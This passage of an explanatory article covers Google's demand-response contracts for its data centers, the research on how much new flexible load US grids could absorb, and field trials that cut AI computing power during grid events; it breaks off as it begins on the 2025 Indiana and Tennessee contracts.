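# Google's data center demand-response contracts and the AI Energy Management Alliance

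## Why utilities pay large customers to use less power at peak times

Google has signed contracts with five US electric utilities under which some of its data centers use less electricity when the local grid is short of supply. The contracts cover up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of demand, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for about 750,000 homes, as Laila Kearney reported for Reuters in March 2026. In September 2026 Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which wants faster grid connections for data centers that can make such cuts. Utilities were paying large customers to use less power at peak times long before the AI boom, because of the way they build grids.

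Demand for electricity spikes on very hot and very cold days, when homes and businesses turn up their cooling or heating. A utility needs enough power plants and wires to meet the highest demand it expects, called peak demand, even if that peak lasts only an hour. Much of this equipment stands idle for most of the year, but ratepayers, the utility's customers, still pay for it. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand across 22 large US grid areas was only 53% of peak demand. A grid can therefore have energy to spare over the year and still be short of capacity, the power it can call on at its peak.

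Planners normally assume that a new data center will draw its full power at every hour, and they check whether the grid could supply it at the worst hour. The assumption is reasonable, since operators try to keep expensive chips busy, but it means that a 500 MW site adds 500 MW to the peak. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025) describes two problems that can then stall interconnection, the studies, upgrades and approvals needed to connect a large customer. The region may lack accredited capacity, the share of a resource's output that grid rules count as dependable at times of need, or the nearby lines and substations may be unable to carry the extra power safely. The paper puts the resulting wait at three to seven years, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the data center, and the cost of supplying each new gigawatt on the usual terms at $764 million. Google funded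 the study and reviewed it before publication, though Norris and colleagues cite even longer waits, of up to ten years at some utilities. Other customers can end up paying much of the cost. In Illinois, the utility Commonwealth Edison reported that large customers had paid 8.2% of their own interconnection costs.

In demand response, a customer uses less electricity when the utility or grid operator asks, usually for payment or a bill credit. The temporary cut is called a curtailment, and the period of tight supply when the utility calls for it is a grid event. Utilities pay for this because they might otherwise need a power plant that runs for only a few dozen hours a year. In 2023, US wholesale markets had 33 GW of registered demand response and retail programs had 31 GW, with some overlap. Factories and other businesses supply most of it. Cryptocurrency miners are the extreme case. Norris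 and colleagues report that one company in Texas at times cut its load by 95% and in one month earned more from demand response than from Bitcoin.

Ordinary data centers mostly stayed out of demand response. Their operators promise tenants uninterrupted service, and experts cited in Bisnow's *Google Partners With 2 Utilities On 'Demand Response'* thought that letting a third party control the power would breach most tenant contracts. The payments were also too small to make up for idle machines. Long waits for a grid connection have changed the calculation, because a developer who faces years in a queue may accept some curtailment in return for an earlier start. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central US, has proposed connecting flexible loads, customers that can reduce or shift their power use on request, in as little as 90 days, according to Latitude Media's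 *A status update on data center flexibility*. A plan from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, was poorly received. Amazon and Microsoft objected to its mandatory curtailment, and Norris pointed out that it offered no defined route to a faster connection.

### Four ways to lower the draw

*Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) observes that a grid operator sees only the power a site takes from the grid, and cannot tell whether the site has paused a computing job or is running a generator. The difference is large for the data center's owner.

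A data center can use less power at peak times by delaying computing or moving it to another site. AI training and batch jobs that no user is waiting for can in principle wait a few hours. Answering a user's question cannot wait, but another site can sometimes do it. In one field demonstration, operators rerouted part of a live AI service from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, with almost no change in response time. Moving work this way requires a second grid that is not also under stress. Chris Dunlap, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, examined 200 hours of grid stress in Northern Illinois and found at least one other grid region operating normally in 198 of them. Both exceptions occurred during a single continental cold snap, the kind of weather when a utility most needs the help.

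Operators can cap chip power by lowering the processors' voltage or frequency, which slows the work without stopping it. By also controlling which jobs run, a very large data center can cut its power use by roughly a quarter for several hours, according to research that Khanal and colleagues cite.

Batteries and on-site generators let a data center draw less power from the grid without changing its computing. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) notes, however, that the backup batteries already in data centers hold little energy and that the usual backup generators burn diesel. Larger batteries or cleaner generators partly solve these problems but cost more. Google's contracts instead rely on adjusting machine-learning workloads, the jobs that train or run AI models.

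### A worked example

Suppose a data center draws a constant 500 MW and agrees to cut its use by 150 MW for 40 hours a year. Without the cuts, it would use 500 × 8,760 = 4.38 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. The cuts total 150 × 40 = 6,000 MWh, about 0.14% of that. But if those 40 hours cover the grid's peak, the data center adds 350 MW to the peak instead of 500 MW, so the utility needs 30% less new capacity to serve it.

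The utility can easily lose that saving if high demand outlasts the contract's limit on each event. Suppose the limit is four hours and a cold snap keeps demand near its peak for ten. In the fifth hour the site is allowed to go back to 500 MW, and a utility that planned for 350 MW is short of power. At the sites that Brancucci and colleagues studied, modeled transmission shortages lasted between 4 and 16 hours.

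The peak can also move, because cutting power use in the 40 highest-demand hours doesn't reduce demand in the 41st. If existing demand in that hour is only 100 MW below the old peak, adding the site's full 500 MW creates a new peak 400 MW above the old one. The cut then saves 100 MW of capacity, not the 150 MW it appeared to offer under the contract. Delayed computing can also create a new peak if it all resumes while demand is still high.

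The worst outcome for the utility is that the data center fails to cut its power use. The grid is then 150 MW short in the hour when it has the least to spare, and other customers may lose power. This makes it very important who controls the cut, and Construction Dive reported in mid-2026 that risk-averse utilities and impatient data center operators had not yet settled that question. A usable contract has to specify how deep a cut may go, how long it may last, how quickly it must take effect and how soon another may follow.

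### How much load a flexible grid could add

Norris and colleagues scaled this reasoning up to the whole country. Their 22 grid areas serve 95% of US peak load, and they asked how much constant new load each could take before total demand passed the highest summer or winter peak it had recorded between 2016 and 2024. They added a flat block of load, *L*, to existing demand, *D*, in every hour of those nine years. Wherever the sum rose above the seasonal peak, *P*, they counted the excess as curtailment:

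curtailment rate = (sum over the year of any positive *D* + *L* − *P*) ÷ (8,760 × *L*)

The study then adjusted the new load, *L*, until the average curtailment rate over the nine years matched a chosen limit. At a limit of 0.25%, the grid could take 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand. That rose to 98 GW at 0.5%, 126 GW at 1%, and 215 GW at 5%. In 88% of the hours with some curtailment, at least half of the new load could keep running.

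When existing demand already equals the old peak, *D* and *P* cancel in the formula and the excess is the whole of *L*, so the new load has to stop drawing power from the grid entirely. The hypothetical site above can shed only 30%, so it would still need some new capacity, whereas the Duke figures describe load that needs none.

The study leaves out transmission limits and the time that power plants need to start and ramp up, and it uses peak demand as a stand-in for the risk of a shortage. Another simplification tends to make the estimate too low, because utilities keep reserves above their historical peaks. The study describes its result as a first-order estimate and cautions against reading it as proof that the US can do without new plants or lines. Norris took a job at Google in November 2025, according to Duke University's *Climate Pathfinder* (2025).

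Some critics doubt that data centers can deliver the cuts. Mytton argues in *If only data centers would participate in demand response* that most cloud software assumes its data center will stay up, and that interrupting a large training run could cost more than the power is worth. Mytton says Google managed earlier reductions because it had advance notice and controlled both the software and the buildings, which operators of shared facilities do not. The energy think tank Ember estimates in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* (October 2026) that only about 3% of global data center capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030, because 87% will run services that must respond at once. That estimate excludes on-site generation and storage, where Ember sees more potential. Google itself told MISO, another Midwestern grid operator, in February 2026 that flexibility is a finite resource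 to use sparingly, as Barnard (2026) recounts in *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job*.

The most thorough check on the Duke numbers so far comes from Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. They froze the US fleet of power plants and batteries at its 2024 level, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant load, and let a model of 16 regions choose the locations that needed the least curtailment. The first 10 GW needed none, largely because existing batteries could discharge at more useful hours. Beyond that, the two methods nearly agree on the energy given up:

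| Estimate | New load | Energy curtailed | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues | 76 GW | 0.25% | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| Johnson and colleagues | 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 4 hours |
| Norris and colleagues | 98 GW | 0.5% | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| Johnson and colleagues | 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 5 hours |
| Norris and colleagues | 126 GW | 1.0% | 366 | 2.5 hours |
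| Johnson and colleagues | 125 GW | 0.9% | 275 | 6 hours |

The disagreement is over the worst hours. With only 50 GW of new load, 14 of the 16 regions need a cut deeper than 90% in at least one hour, and the longest event lasts eight hours. At 100 GW, the longest event in one region lasts 43 hours. By comparison, a working AI data center cut its power use by 25% for three hours in a demonstration cited by Johnson and colleagues. A site facing a 90% cut would have to shut down or own enough batteries and generators to replace grid power, in which case the customer would be supplying the capacity that the utility avoided building.

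Location makes matters worse, because developers' announcements imply about 13 GW of new data center load by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, while the model would put less than 4 GW there. Serving the announced load from existing plants would require curtailment in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues therefore judge that the alliance overstates the practical limit by about a factor of two when it claims that flexible operation could fit roughly 100 GW onto the existing grid. The model does find room for 100 GW, so their judgment is about how much curtailment data centers could bear. They describe their totals as upper bounds, which is mostly fair, but they assume that no region had spare reserves in 2024, so any region that did could take more load.

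Partial cuts like those at the invented site are easier to assess if utilities keep building plants. A follow-up Duke study, summarized in the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), allowed for new plants and found that flexible data centers would reduce the need for new gas capacity by 10% to 50% and, in most scenarios, save the power system $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade. Making 20% of each data center's demand flexible would reduce new gas construction by nearly 20%, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. Brancucci and colleagues also tested a 20% share, in PJM, and found a smaller benefit. Each gigawatt of data center demand needed 273 MW less new generation and storage and cost $78 million less to supply, a saving of about a tenth.

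## 2020 to 2023: Google learns to delay non-urgent computing

Google's demand response grew out of software that its engineers wrote to help meet a climate goal, which was to run its data centers on carbon-free electricity at every hour of the day by 2030. Buying enough wind and solar power to match its yearly use could not achieve that, because the wind drops and the sun sets. In April 2020 Google announced that it would address part of the problem by running some computing jobs when clean power was plentiful. Sverdlik reported in *Google says some computing its data centers do can wait* (2020) that Google planned to do this in all its data centers. The first version could move work only to another time of day within the same data center, according to Google's *Our data centers now work harder when the sun shines*.

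In 2021, the company's engineers published the method in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues). Their system plans one day at a time for each cluster, a group of many thousands of machines that share one job scheduler.

### How the system plans a day

Google already gave every job a tier, which determines how reliably the job gets machines. The high tiers hold services that people use around the clock, such as Search and Maps. The system never delays these services or the work that cloud customers run on machines they rent from Google. The lower tiers hold jobs that can wait as long as they finish within 24 hours. Video processing is the usual example, but Radovanović and colleagues also mention simulation, data compaction and some machine learning.

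A cluster's total workload is fairly steady, even though no one can predict exactly which jobs will arrive tomorrow. Each day the system forecasts the cluster's urgent computing hour by hour. For delayable work it forecasts only the day's total, which is easier to predict than the timing, since the system will change the timing itself. For more than 90% of clusters, the median error in the forecast of urgent work was below 10%. The errors for delayable work were larger. An outside company, Tomorrow, supplied forecasts of each grid's carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The average error in these forecasts ranged from 0.4% to 26%, depending on the grid and how far ahead the forecast reached.

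A separate model estimates power use from processor use, usually with an error below 5%. Utilities plan in megawatts, so Google needs this model to estimate how much power it saves by limiting computing.

The system uses these forecasts to set a ceiling on the computing that each cluster may reserve in each hour of the next day. Radovanović and colleagues call the series of 24 ceilings a virtual capacity curve. When the forecast shows a high-carbon hour, the ceiling can drop below what the machines could handle. Google's scheduler then works as if the cluster were smaller. It places urgent jobs first, and delayable jobs wait in a queue until there is room. The scheduler makes hundreds of thousands of placement decisions a second, so it helped that the engineers could limit the capacity available to it without changing its rules.

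To choose the ceilings, the system minimizes a cost across all of Google's clusters:

cost = *a* × (sum over clusters and hours of carbon intensity × expected power) + *b* × (sum over clusters of the day's highest power)

Here *a* is a price on each kilogram of carbon dioxide and *b* is a price on each megawatt of peak power. The formula includes the second term because Google has to build its data centers for their own peaks. If the system minimized only carbon, it would crowd work into the cleanest hours, and Google might need more machines to run it all.

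The ceilings must also stay within fixed limits. The hourly changes in delayable work must add up to zero over the day, so the cluster makes up whatever it postpones. No cluster can exceed the capacity of its machines or run a serious risk of tripping its circuit breakers. At some campuses, the electricity contract sets a maximum power draw, and the clusters' combined peaks must stay below it.

The last step is to check that the day's work will still get done. The 24 ceilings must add up to enough computing to meet the day's demand on about 97 days in 100, based on the forecast errors of the previous 90 days. If demand comes close to that total two days in a row, the system can stop limiting the cluster for a week while the forecasts adjust.

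Suppose a cluster has room for 100 units of computing an hour, of which urgent work needs 60 and delayable work averages 10. If the ceiling falls to 65 for six hours, urgent work continues and delayable work drops from 10 units to 5. The 30 postponed units move to the other 18 hours of the day, raising the load there from 70 to about 71.7. Computing during the six hours falls by only 7%, because most of the cluster's work was urgent.

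The safety margin limits how long the ceiling can stay low. This cluster needs 70 × 24 = 1,680 units a day. With a margin of 18%, the day's hourly ceilings must add up to 1,982, so they can stay at 65 for almost 12 hours if they rise to 100 for the rest of the day. With a margin of 33%, they must add up to 2,234, which leaves less than five hours at 65. A cluster with unpredictable work needs a larger margin, so it can lower its ceiling only for a short time.

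### What the limits did to power use

Radovanović and colleagues show three real clusters on a day they selected. In the first, where the ceilings averaged 18% above the load, delayable work fell by about half in the highest-carbon hours and the cluster's power fell by 8% for six hours. In the second, where the margin was 33%, power also fell by about 8%, but only for three hours. The third had little delayable work, and its power use hardly changed. On any given day, about a tenth of Google's clusters were too full to limit or lacked the data for a forecast.

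A randomized experiment gives a better idea of the average effect. Each day for two months from February 2021, the engineers randomly assigned each cluster on one campus to run with or without the carbon-based limits. In the highest-carbon hours, clusters with the limits used 1% to 2% less power than the same clusters on days without them.

A utility would barely notice a cut of that size, which frees 5 to 10 MW at a 500 MW data center. But the system was balancing carbon against Google's infrastructure costs every day, and it was not set to make the deepest cut it could for a few hours a year. The engineers also tried a higher carbon price with longer and deeper cuts. The limited clusters then did slightly less delayable work over the whole day, perhaps because some jobs could not wait that long and others moved to a different cluster. That would suit a utility, since the local load still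 falls, but it broke the rule that each cluster should finish its own work within the day.

The engineers did not convert the savings into tonnes of carbon dioxide. They had used each grid's average carbon intensity, and the power plant that responds to a small change in demand may be cleaner or dirtier than the average. They left the choice of the best signal to later research.

### From carbon forecasts to grid events

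A schedule that avoids high-carbon hours can still add to peak demand. In one example from the 2021 paper, carbon intensity was highest around midday, so the system moved work to the evening and early morning. Google treats 5 pm to 9 pm as the typical peak period in Europe, when a utility there would want less computing. To be useful in a shortage, the software needed a signal from the grid operator.

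Google's system already had much of what demand response requires. Radovanović and colleagues named demand response as a possible extension, and their system could already keep a campus's electricity use below the maximum in its contract. A grid event amounts to a lower maximum for a few hours. Google then added a way to move work between data centers, which Koningstein (2021) describes in *We now do more computing where there's cleaner energy*. It began with media processing, such as encoding YouTube videos. These jobs can run in many locations, although privacy laws rule out some locations.

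In October 2023 Google announced that it had used these tools in a demand-response pilot. Mehra and Hasegawa (2023) describe the process in *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers*. A utility or grid operator notifies Google that it expects a grid event, for example because of extreme weather. Google enters the place and time into its global planning system, and an algorithm produces hourly limits on non-urgent work for specified data centers. Google runs the postponed work after the event or, where feasible, in a data center on a different grid. The pilot required no additional computer hardware, and Google says services such as Search and Google Cloud performed as usual.

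Savannah Goodman, Google's data and climate science lead, told Latitude Media that the algorithm generates an enhanced version of the capacity curve. The utilities needed little new data because they already forecast their own shortages. Before summer, a utility can tell Google how many events it normally has, at what hours and for how long. Google then simulates how much power it could cut and how many events it could handle that season. *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the company still uses the platform for both purposes and quotes Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, as saying that the two sets of capabilities are very similar.

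The pilot relied on advance notice, which limits the emergencies it can help with. The 2021 system set its limits once a day, before the day began. Northern Wasco County PUD, the public utility that worked with Google in The Dalles, Oregon, also describes the capability they demonstrated as day-ahead. When a power plant breaks down without warning, there is no time to plan a day ahead. A shortage lasting several days would also be difficult, because jobs that must finish within 24 hours cannot wait for it to end. Google would have to send them to another grid or let them run.

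### Trials in Europe, Asia and the United States

Google made many of its early cuts in power use on a fixed schedule. Natural gas was scarce in Europe in the winter of 2022–23, so from December to March the company scheduled daily reductions from 5 pm to 9 pm at its data centers in Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Finland and Denmark. Fixed hours are the easiest kind of demand response for a system that plans a day ahead, because it knows when to cut and can run the postponed work in the other 20 hours. In US trials, which were closer to real grid events, Google worked with local utilities to reduce its power use in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast during heat waves and winter storms.

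It is unclear how much power the trials saved. Mehra and Hasegawa give no megawatt figures. Goodman declined to give Latitude Media specific metrics, but said that Google had responded "very consistently" to notices and that the amount it could offer varied by region. Two of Google's partners, the Oregon utility and the Dutch energy company Eneco, also described their pilots as successful, but their statements appeared in Google's own announcement and included no figures. The trials are therefore good evidence that Google could act on a utility's notice, but not of how large a cut the utility could count on.

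Google's arrangement in Belgium is the best documented, although the published figures describe a battery and not the computing. Google installed the battery at its large Saint-Ghislain campus to reduce its use of backup diesel generators. In April 2022, Centrica, the British energy company that connects the battery to the grid, announced that the battery could deliver 2.75 MW and store 5.5 MWh. Half of that energy, enough for one hour at full power, was for programs run by Elia, which operates Belgium's transmission grid. Data Center Dynamics' *Google picks Fluence for 2.75MW grid-supporting battery system in Belgium* estimates that the campus draws a few hundred megawatts, so the battery could cover about 1% of its demand.

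Google's computing cuts in Belgium began with the evening reductions of 2022–23, separately from the battery partnership, which dates from 2020. Centrica's trading arm, Centrica Energy, later added the cuts to that partnership. Centrica Energy's *Demand response in action* explains that the company's algorithm now activates the batteries and the computing cuts together. An outside company therefore helps decide when the data center reduces its power use, which Google can accept more easily than an operator with tenants can.

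The combined arrangement came well after the 2023 pilot. Google (2025) said in its annual environmental report that it was still working with Centrica Energy and Elia to integrate the computing cuts with the battery. It also planned to join Belgium's capacity remuneration mechanism, which pays for capacity to be available when supply is short. Joining would be a stronger commitment than a voluntary evening reduction. The mechanism secured 1,700 MW in its first auction, for 2025–26, but the size of Google's contribution is not public.

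State of Green's *Transforming industrial and corporate energy flexibility into value* (2026), a case study of the partnership, reports no measured result from Saint-Ghislain. It cites a 12% fall in emissions from energy use at Google's data centers worldwide in 2024, which Wittenberg attributes largely to cleaner power on the US grid. It also estimates that 1 MW of flexible power, available for a year, avoids about 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This general estimate is based on replacing gas plants that idle in reserve and would apply to any flexible customer in Belgium.

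Taiwan has an island grid and cannot import power from its neighbors when supplies run low, which happens mostly in summer. In the summers of 2022 and 2023, Google lowered its data center's power use every day during peak hours under a reliability program run by the Taiwan Power Company. Google has stayed in the program since, and its 2025 report mentions that the utility appreciates this. The report does not give the size of these cuts in megawatts either. As in Europe, the cuts were daily and predictable, so they provide little evidence of how the data center would respond to a sudden shortage.

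### Why this did not yet cover AI

These programs relied on postponing tasks such as video processing. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes the company's first demand-response tools as a way to shift jobs like YouTube processing. The 2021 paper also lists machine learning among the work that could wait, but its results are for whole clusters and do not show how much of the saving, if any, came from machine learning. Google did not report cuts aimed specifically at machine-learning work until it tested them in Nebraska in 2024.

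By then AI was driving much of the growth in demand that worried utilities. A new data center built mainly for AI might have little video processing to postpone, and in the 2021 trials the cluster with little delayable work had barely reduced its power use.

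## 2024 and 2025: tests on machine-learning work

In January 2024 a winter storm named Gerri brought wind chills as low as −40°F to eastern Nebraska, and Omaha Public Power District (OPPD), the local public utility, lost several generating units. Low water in the Missouri River forced OPPD to shut down coal units that rely on the river for cooling. Ice built up on the water-filtration equipment at its North Omaha plant, and frozen instruments tripped two units at Nebraska City, as Schulte (2024) recounts in *‘All-hands-on-deck’ effort, diverse energy sources aid storm response*. OPPD asked its customers to turn down their thermostats and avoid running appliances at peak hours, although the Southwest Power Pool had not ordered any curtailment. It also asked its biggest customers, including a Google data center, to cut their electricity use, according to *Keeping the Lights On* (2024), an episode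 of Google's podcast *Where the Internet Lives*.

OPPD's customers together used about 50 MW less on Monday morning and 75 MW less during a critical stretch on Tuesday morning. OPPD (2024) reported that week that its chief executive thought plentiful wind power had helped even more. OPPD did not break down the savings by customer. If the 75 MW includes the data center's cut, Google accounted for only part of it, since homes and other businesses contributed too.

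In August 2025, Google announced that it had reduced the power used by machine-learning workloads during three grid events in a 2024 demonstration with OPPD. The storm may have been one of the three, but Google has not said so. OPPD's accounts of the storm don't mention machine learning. Google had already tried its earlier demand-response tools in Nebraska, so the data center could have met the January request by postponing video processing instead. Latitude Media calls the three events emergencies, but Google's term, "grid events", could also cover cuts that it had arranged with the utility in advance.

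Neither Google nor OPPD has published the dates of the three events, the megawatts saved, how long the cuts lasted or how quickly they took effect. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), written by Google executives, describes the company's demand response but does not mention Omaha. Google has disclosed equally little about a later cut at an Oklahoma data center. Wittenberg reports that the company lowered demand there during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, at the request of the Grand River Dam Authority, but does not give the size of the cut. The Omaha tests are therefore evidence that Google could reduce machine-learning power at one utility on three occasions. Utilities that later negotiated with Google may have seen the data, but outside planners cannot use the tests to estimate how many megawatts a data center would provide.

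### How to cut machine-learning power

Google has also said little about its method. Terrell (2026) writes in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the company limits or shifts a portion of its machine-learning workloads. Published research gives more detail on the options, which depend on the kind of work. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a description of Google's AI systems, divides the work into training, bulk inference and real-time serving. Bulk inference runs a finished model over a large batch of stored data, while real-time serving answers users who are waiting.

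A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can restart. An operator can therefore save a checkpoint, pause the run and resume it after the grid event. A three-hour pause delays a 30-day run by only about 0.4%, but expensive chips stand idle in the meantime and still draw some power. Mughees and colleagues put a facility's idle power at 20% to 25% of full power, so an operator relying on pauses alone would have to stop about a third of the chips to cut the site's power by a quarter.

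An operator can cap the chips' power without stopping the job, and the cap takes effect almost at once and needs no checkpoint. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) found in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that capping Nvidia A100 chips slightly below their design power of about 400 watts slowed the work only modestly, while lower caps slowed it much more. Mid-range caps slowed training a model from scratch more than they slowed fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) or inference. An operator can also move a job onto fewer chips, but a training job then needs a checkpoint and a restart.

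Batch jobs such as bulk inference can start later, but the time needed to catch up depends on how much spare capacity the data center has afterward. If output falls in proportion to power, a 25% cut for three hours loses 45 minutes of normal output. A cluster that can run only 5% above its normal rate would need 15 hours to catch up, and another grid event could begin before it finished. Sending the work to another data center avoids the backlog if suitable chips are free there.

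Real-time services remain the hardest loads to cut. Google says its flexibility is limited not only with Search and Maps but also with cloud customers in essential industries such as healthcare, who need high reliability. A hospital's software may have to respond just when the utility wants less demand. "Some of our loads can't be curtailed," Terrell told St. John in *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

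Simulations suggest that live AI services have some flexibility in how much power they use. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) models reducing the number of requests each chip handles at once, which lowers its power use but makes other requests wait. In the case it examines, the service could sustain a 30% power cut for hours, but a 40% cut for only about 75 seconds before the queue grew too long. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) simulates sending some queries to a smaller model that uses less power. Users who need the larger model's abilities would get worse answers, so the method depends on knowing which queries the smaller model can answer well enough.

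### The Energy Department's finding and DCFlex

According to St. John, a 2024 advisory report for the US Department of Energy found no US data centers except Google's that adjusted their operations to grid conditions. The cuts Google had described publicly by then involved jobs like video processing. The report recommended research into delaying or relocating AI training and into spreading users' queries across several data centers. Varun Sivaram told Wittenberg that reading the report led to the founding of Emerald AI, the startup that later ran the Phoenix trial.

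In October 2024, EPRI launched DCFlex, a three-year program to test flexible data centers under real conditions. *EPRI Launches Initiative to Enhance Data Center Flexibility and Grid Reliability* (Power Systems Design, 2024) lists 15 founding members, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, the utilities Duke Energy and Southern Company, and the grid operators PJM and ERCOT, which serves most of Texas. By 2026 the program had more than 65 members.

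Google also offered its data center in Lenoir, North Carolina, as a test site, and works with Duke Energy there. Google's Briana Kobor explained in EPRI Journal's *Flexible Loads, Resilient Grids* (2025) that one aim was to agree on operating and communication procedures that would let the utility rely on the cuts. In a September presentation, EPRI's Sweeney (2025) labeled Lenoir a test of "cloud workload flexibility" and Phoenix a test of "AI workload flexibility". It is unclear from the label whether Google slowed any machine-learning jobs at Lenoir. EPRI's 2026 summary of the program, *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, gives no results from the site.

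DCFlex also produced Flex MOSAIC, a common way to describe what a flexible customer can do. EPRI released it in March 2026, and Google signed an open letter supporting it. It groups customers into five classes by how much notice they need, how deep and long their cuts can be, how often they can repeat them, how fast their power changes and when they are available. If the Omaha results included those details, a utility could compare them with its own shortages.

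### The Phoenix trial

The first detailed measurements came from an Oracle data center in Phoenix, where Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia, EPRI and two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project. Colangelo and colleagues published the results in July 2025, a month before Google announced its first contracts to cut power use from machine learning. Most of them worked for Emerald AI, whose software they were testing.

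The cluster ran training, fine-tuning and inference jobs on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which can draw about 100 kilowatts in total. The utilities required it to ramp down over 15 minutes to 25% below its average power, hold that cut for three hours, and ramp back up over another 15 minutes. Power also had to stay below its earlier level when the event ended, so that postponed work would not create a new spike. The cluster met these requirements on May 1 and May 3, 2025, during each utility's peak hours.

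The team gave each job a tier that limited how much its average speed could fall over three to six hours. The strictest tier allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed 10%, 25% or 50%. A simulator predicted how each job would respond to a power cap, a pause or a smaller share of the chips, and the control software chose a combination that met the power target within the tiers' limits. On May 1 it paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips. On May 3 it combined pauses with power caps and spread the slowdown across the jobs according to their tiers. The team also tried cutting power use from the most flexible jobs first, which disturbed fewer jobs.

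In another test, the team replayed California's grid emergency of August 2020. The cluster first cut its power by 15%, then by another 10 percentage points when the simulated shortage worsened. Altogether the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit.

This promise is weaker than it may sound, because a job in the loosest tier could run at half speed and still count as a success. The team chose the tiers with advice from its industry partners, so the trial did not test whether paying customers would accept them. The team also measured every job's response to power limits before the experiments, whereas a commercial cloud provider would often have to manage jobs it had never seen.

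The mix of work matters just as much to how far a data center can cut its power. The team did not reduce power to real-time services in the strictest tier. If such services used half of a data center's power, the operator would have to halve the power of everything else to cut the total by 25%. If they used 80%, shutting down every other job would cut the total by only 20%.

The 25% figure also covers only the chips' power, which the team measured with Nvidia's monitoring software. A utility meters the whole site, including other computer equipment and cooling. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* assumes another 300 watts of equipment per chip and adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses. On those assumptions, a site with 400-watt chips would draw 840 watts per chip. Cutting each chip's power by 25% would lower this to 720 watts, a reduction of 14%. The reduction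 could be larger if the other equipment also used less power during the event.

### London, Virginia and Illinois

In December 2025, Emerald AI and its partners ran a tougher test in London on a 130 kW cluster owned by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster had only 96 chips, but they were newer Nvidia models that draw far more power. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* that EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 grid events over five days. The events contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all.

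Some events came without warning. In one, based on a 2019 lightning strike that disrupted the British grid, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it held cuts of between 10% and 40% for two to ten hours while high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. The test improved on the one in Phoenix in that the control software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish, and the team checked its chip readings against power meters on the equipment racks.

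Such speed would help in sudden shortages, which Google's day-ahead planning could not handle. But Nebius had taken the cluster out of commercial use for the test, according to EPRI. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and bulk inference, so no live customer services had to be kept running during the deep cuts.

The demonstration that moved queries from Virginia to Illinois did address live services. It linked two sites, in Ashburn and Chicago, each with a 60 kW cluster of 80 Nvidia chips running the same language model. When the team capped power to the Ashburn chips for three hours, software sent about 10% of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Answers from Ashburn took about 30 milliseconds longer to begin, which is a small enough delay for a chatbot. However, the queries came in a steady stream from a testing tool, and Chicago had spare chips to handle them. A real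 service would need that spare capacity at its busiest hours.

### From a small cluster to a campus

The Phoenix cluster was about 1/5,000 the size of a 500 MW campus. Its finding that software can coordinate many chips closely enough to follow a utility's instructions still applies at that scale, because adding more clusters need not make each one harder to control. A large campus with thousands of unrelated jobs might even be easier to manage because no single job would matter much.

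Demand response would be harder at a campus that devotes most of its chips to one training run. The Phoenix jobs whose speed Colangelo and colleagues charted used between 16 and 64 chips, so the software could slow one job and spare another. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. Given the idle power that Mughees and colleagues report, pausing a run that filled the campus would cut power by 75% or more, when the utility might have asked for 30%. Power caps would allow a smaller cut, but in Phoenix mid-range caps slowed training from scratch more than other work.

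Cutting power quickly also becomes a risk at this scale. A 30% cut in 40 seconds is harmless at 130 kW, but at a 500 MW campus it would remove 150 MW of demand. In July 2026, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing more than 3 GW to disconnect from the grid, and the sudden loss of demand raised the voltage across the region. The data centers disconnected to protect their equipment, not as part of demand response, but the incident shows why a utility might want a large campus to reduce its power gradually.

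Unlike the trial sites, Google can choose suitable locations for its cuts in power use. But it does much of its machine learning on TPUs, chips it designed itself, and the published trials all used Nvidia chips, so the measured slowdowns may not apply to Google's hardware.

EPRI planned another test, the Aurora project, for late 2026. This DCFlex demonstration in the US would target nearly 100 MW of flexible AI load, more than 700 times the power of the London cluster.

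## August 2025 to April 2026: the first contracts, in Indiana and Tennessee

On August 4, 2025, Google announced demand-response agreements with two utilities: Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), which serves parts of Indiana and Michigan, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility in the Southeast. Google said the agreements were its first to target machine-learning work and that they built on its tests in Omaha. A contract is far more useful to a utility than a test. The Omaha Public Power District (OPPD) could welcome Google's help in a storm, but no planner would cancel a power plant because of it.

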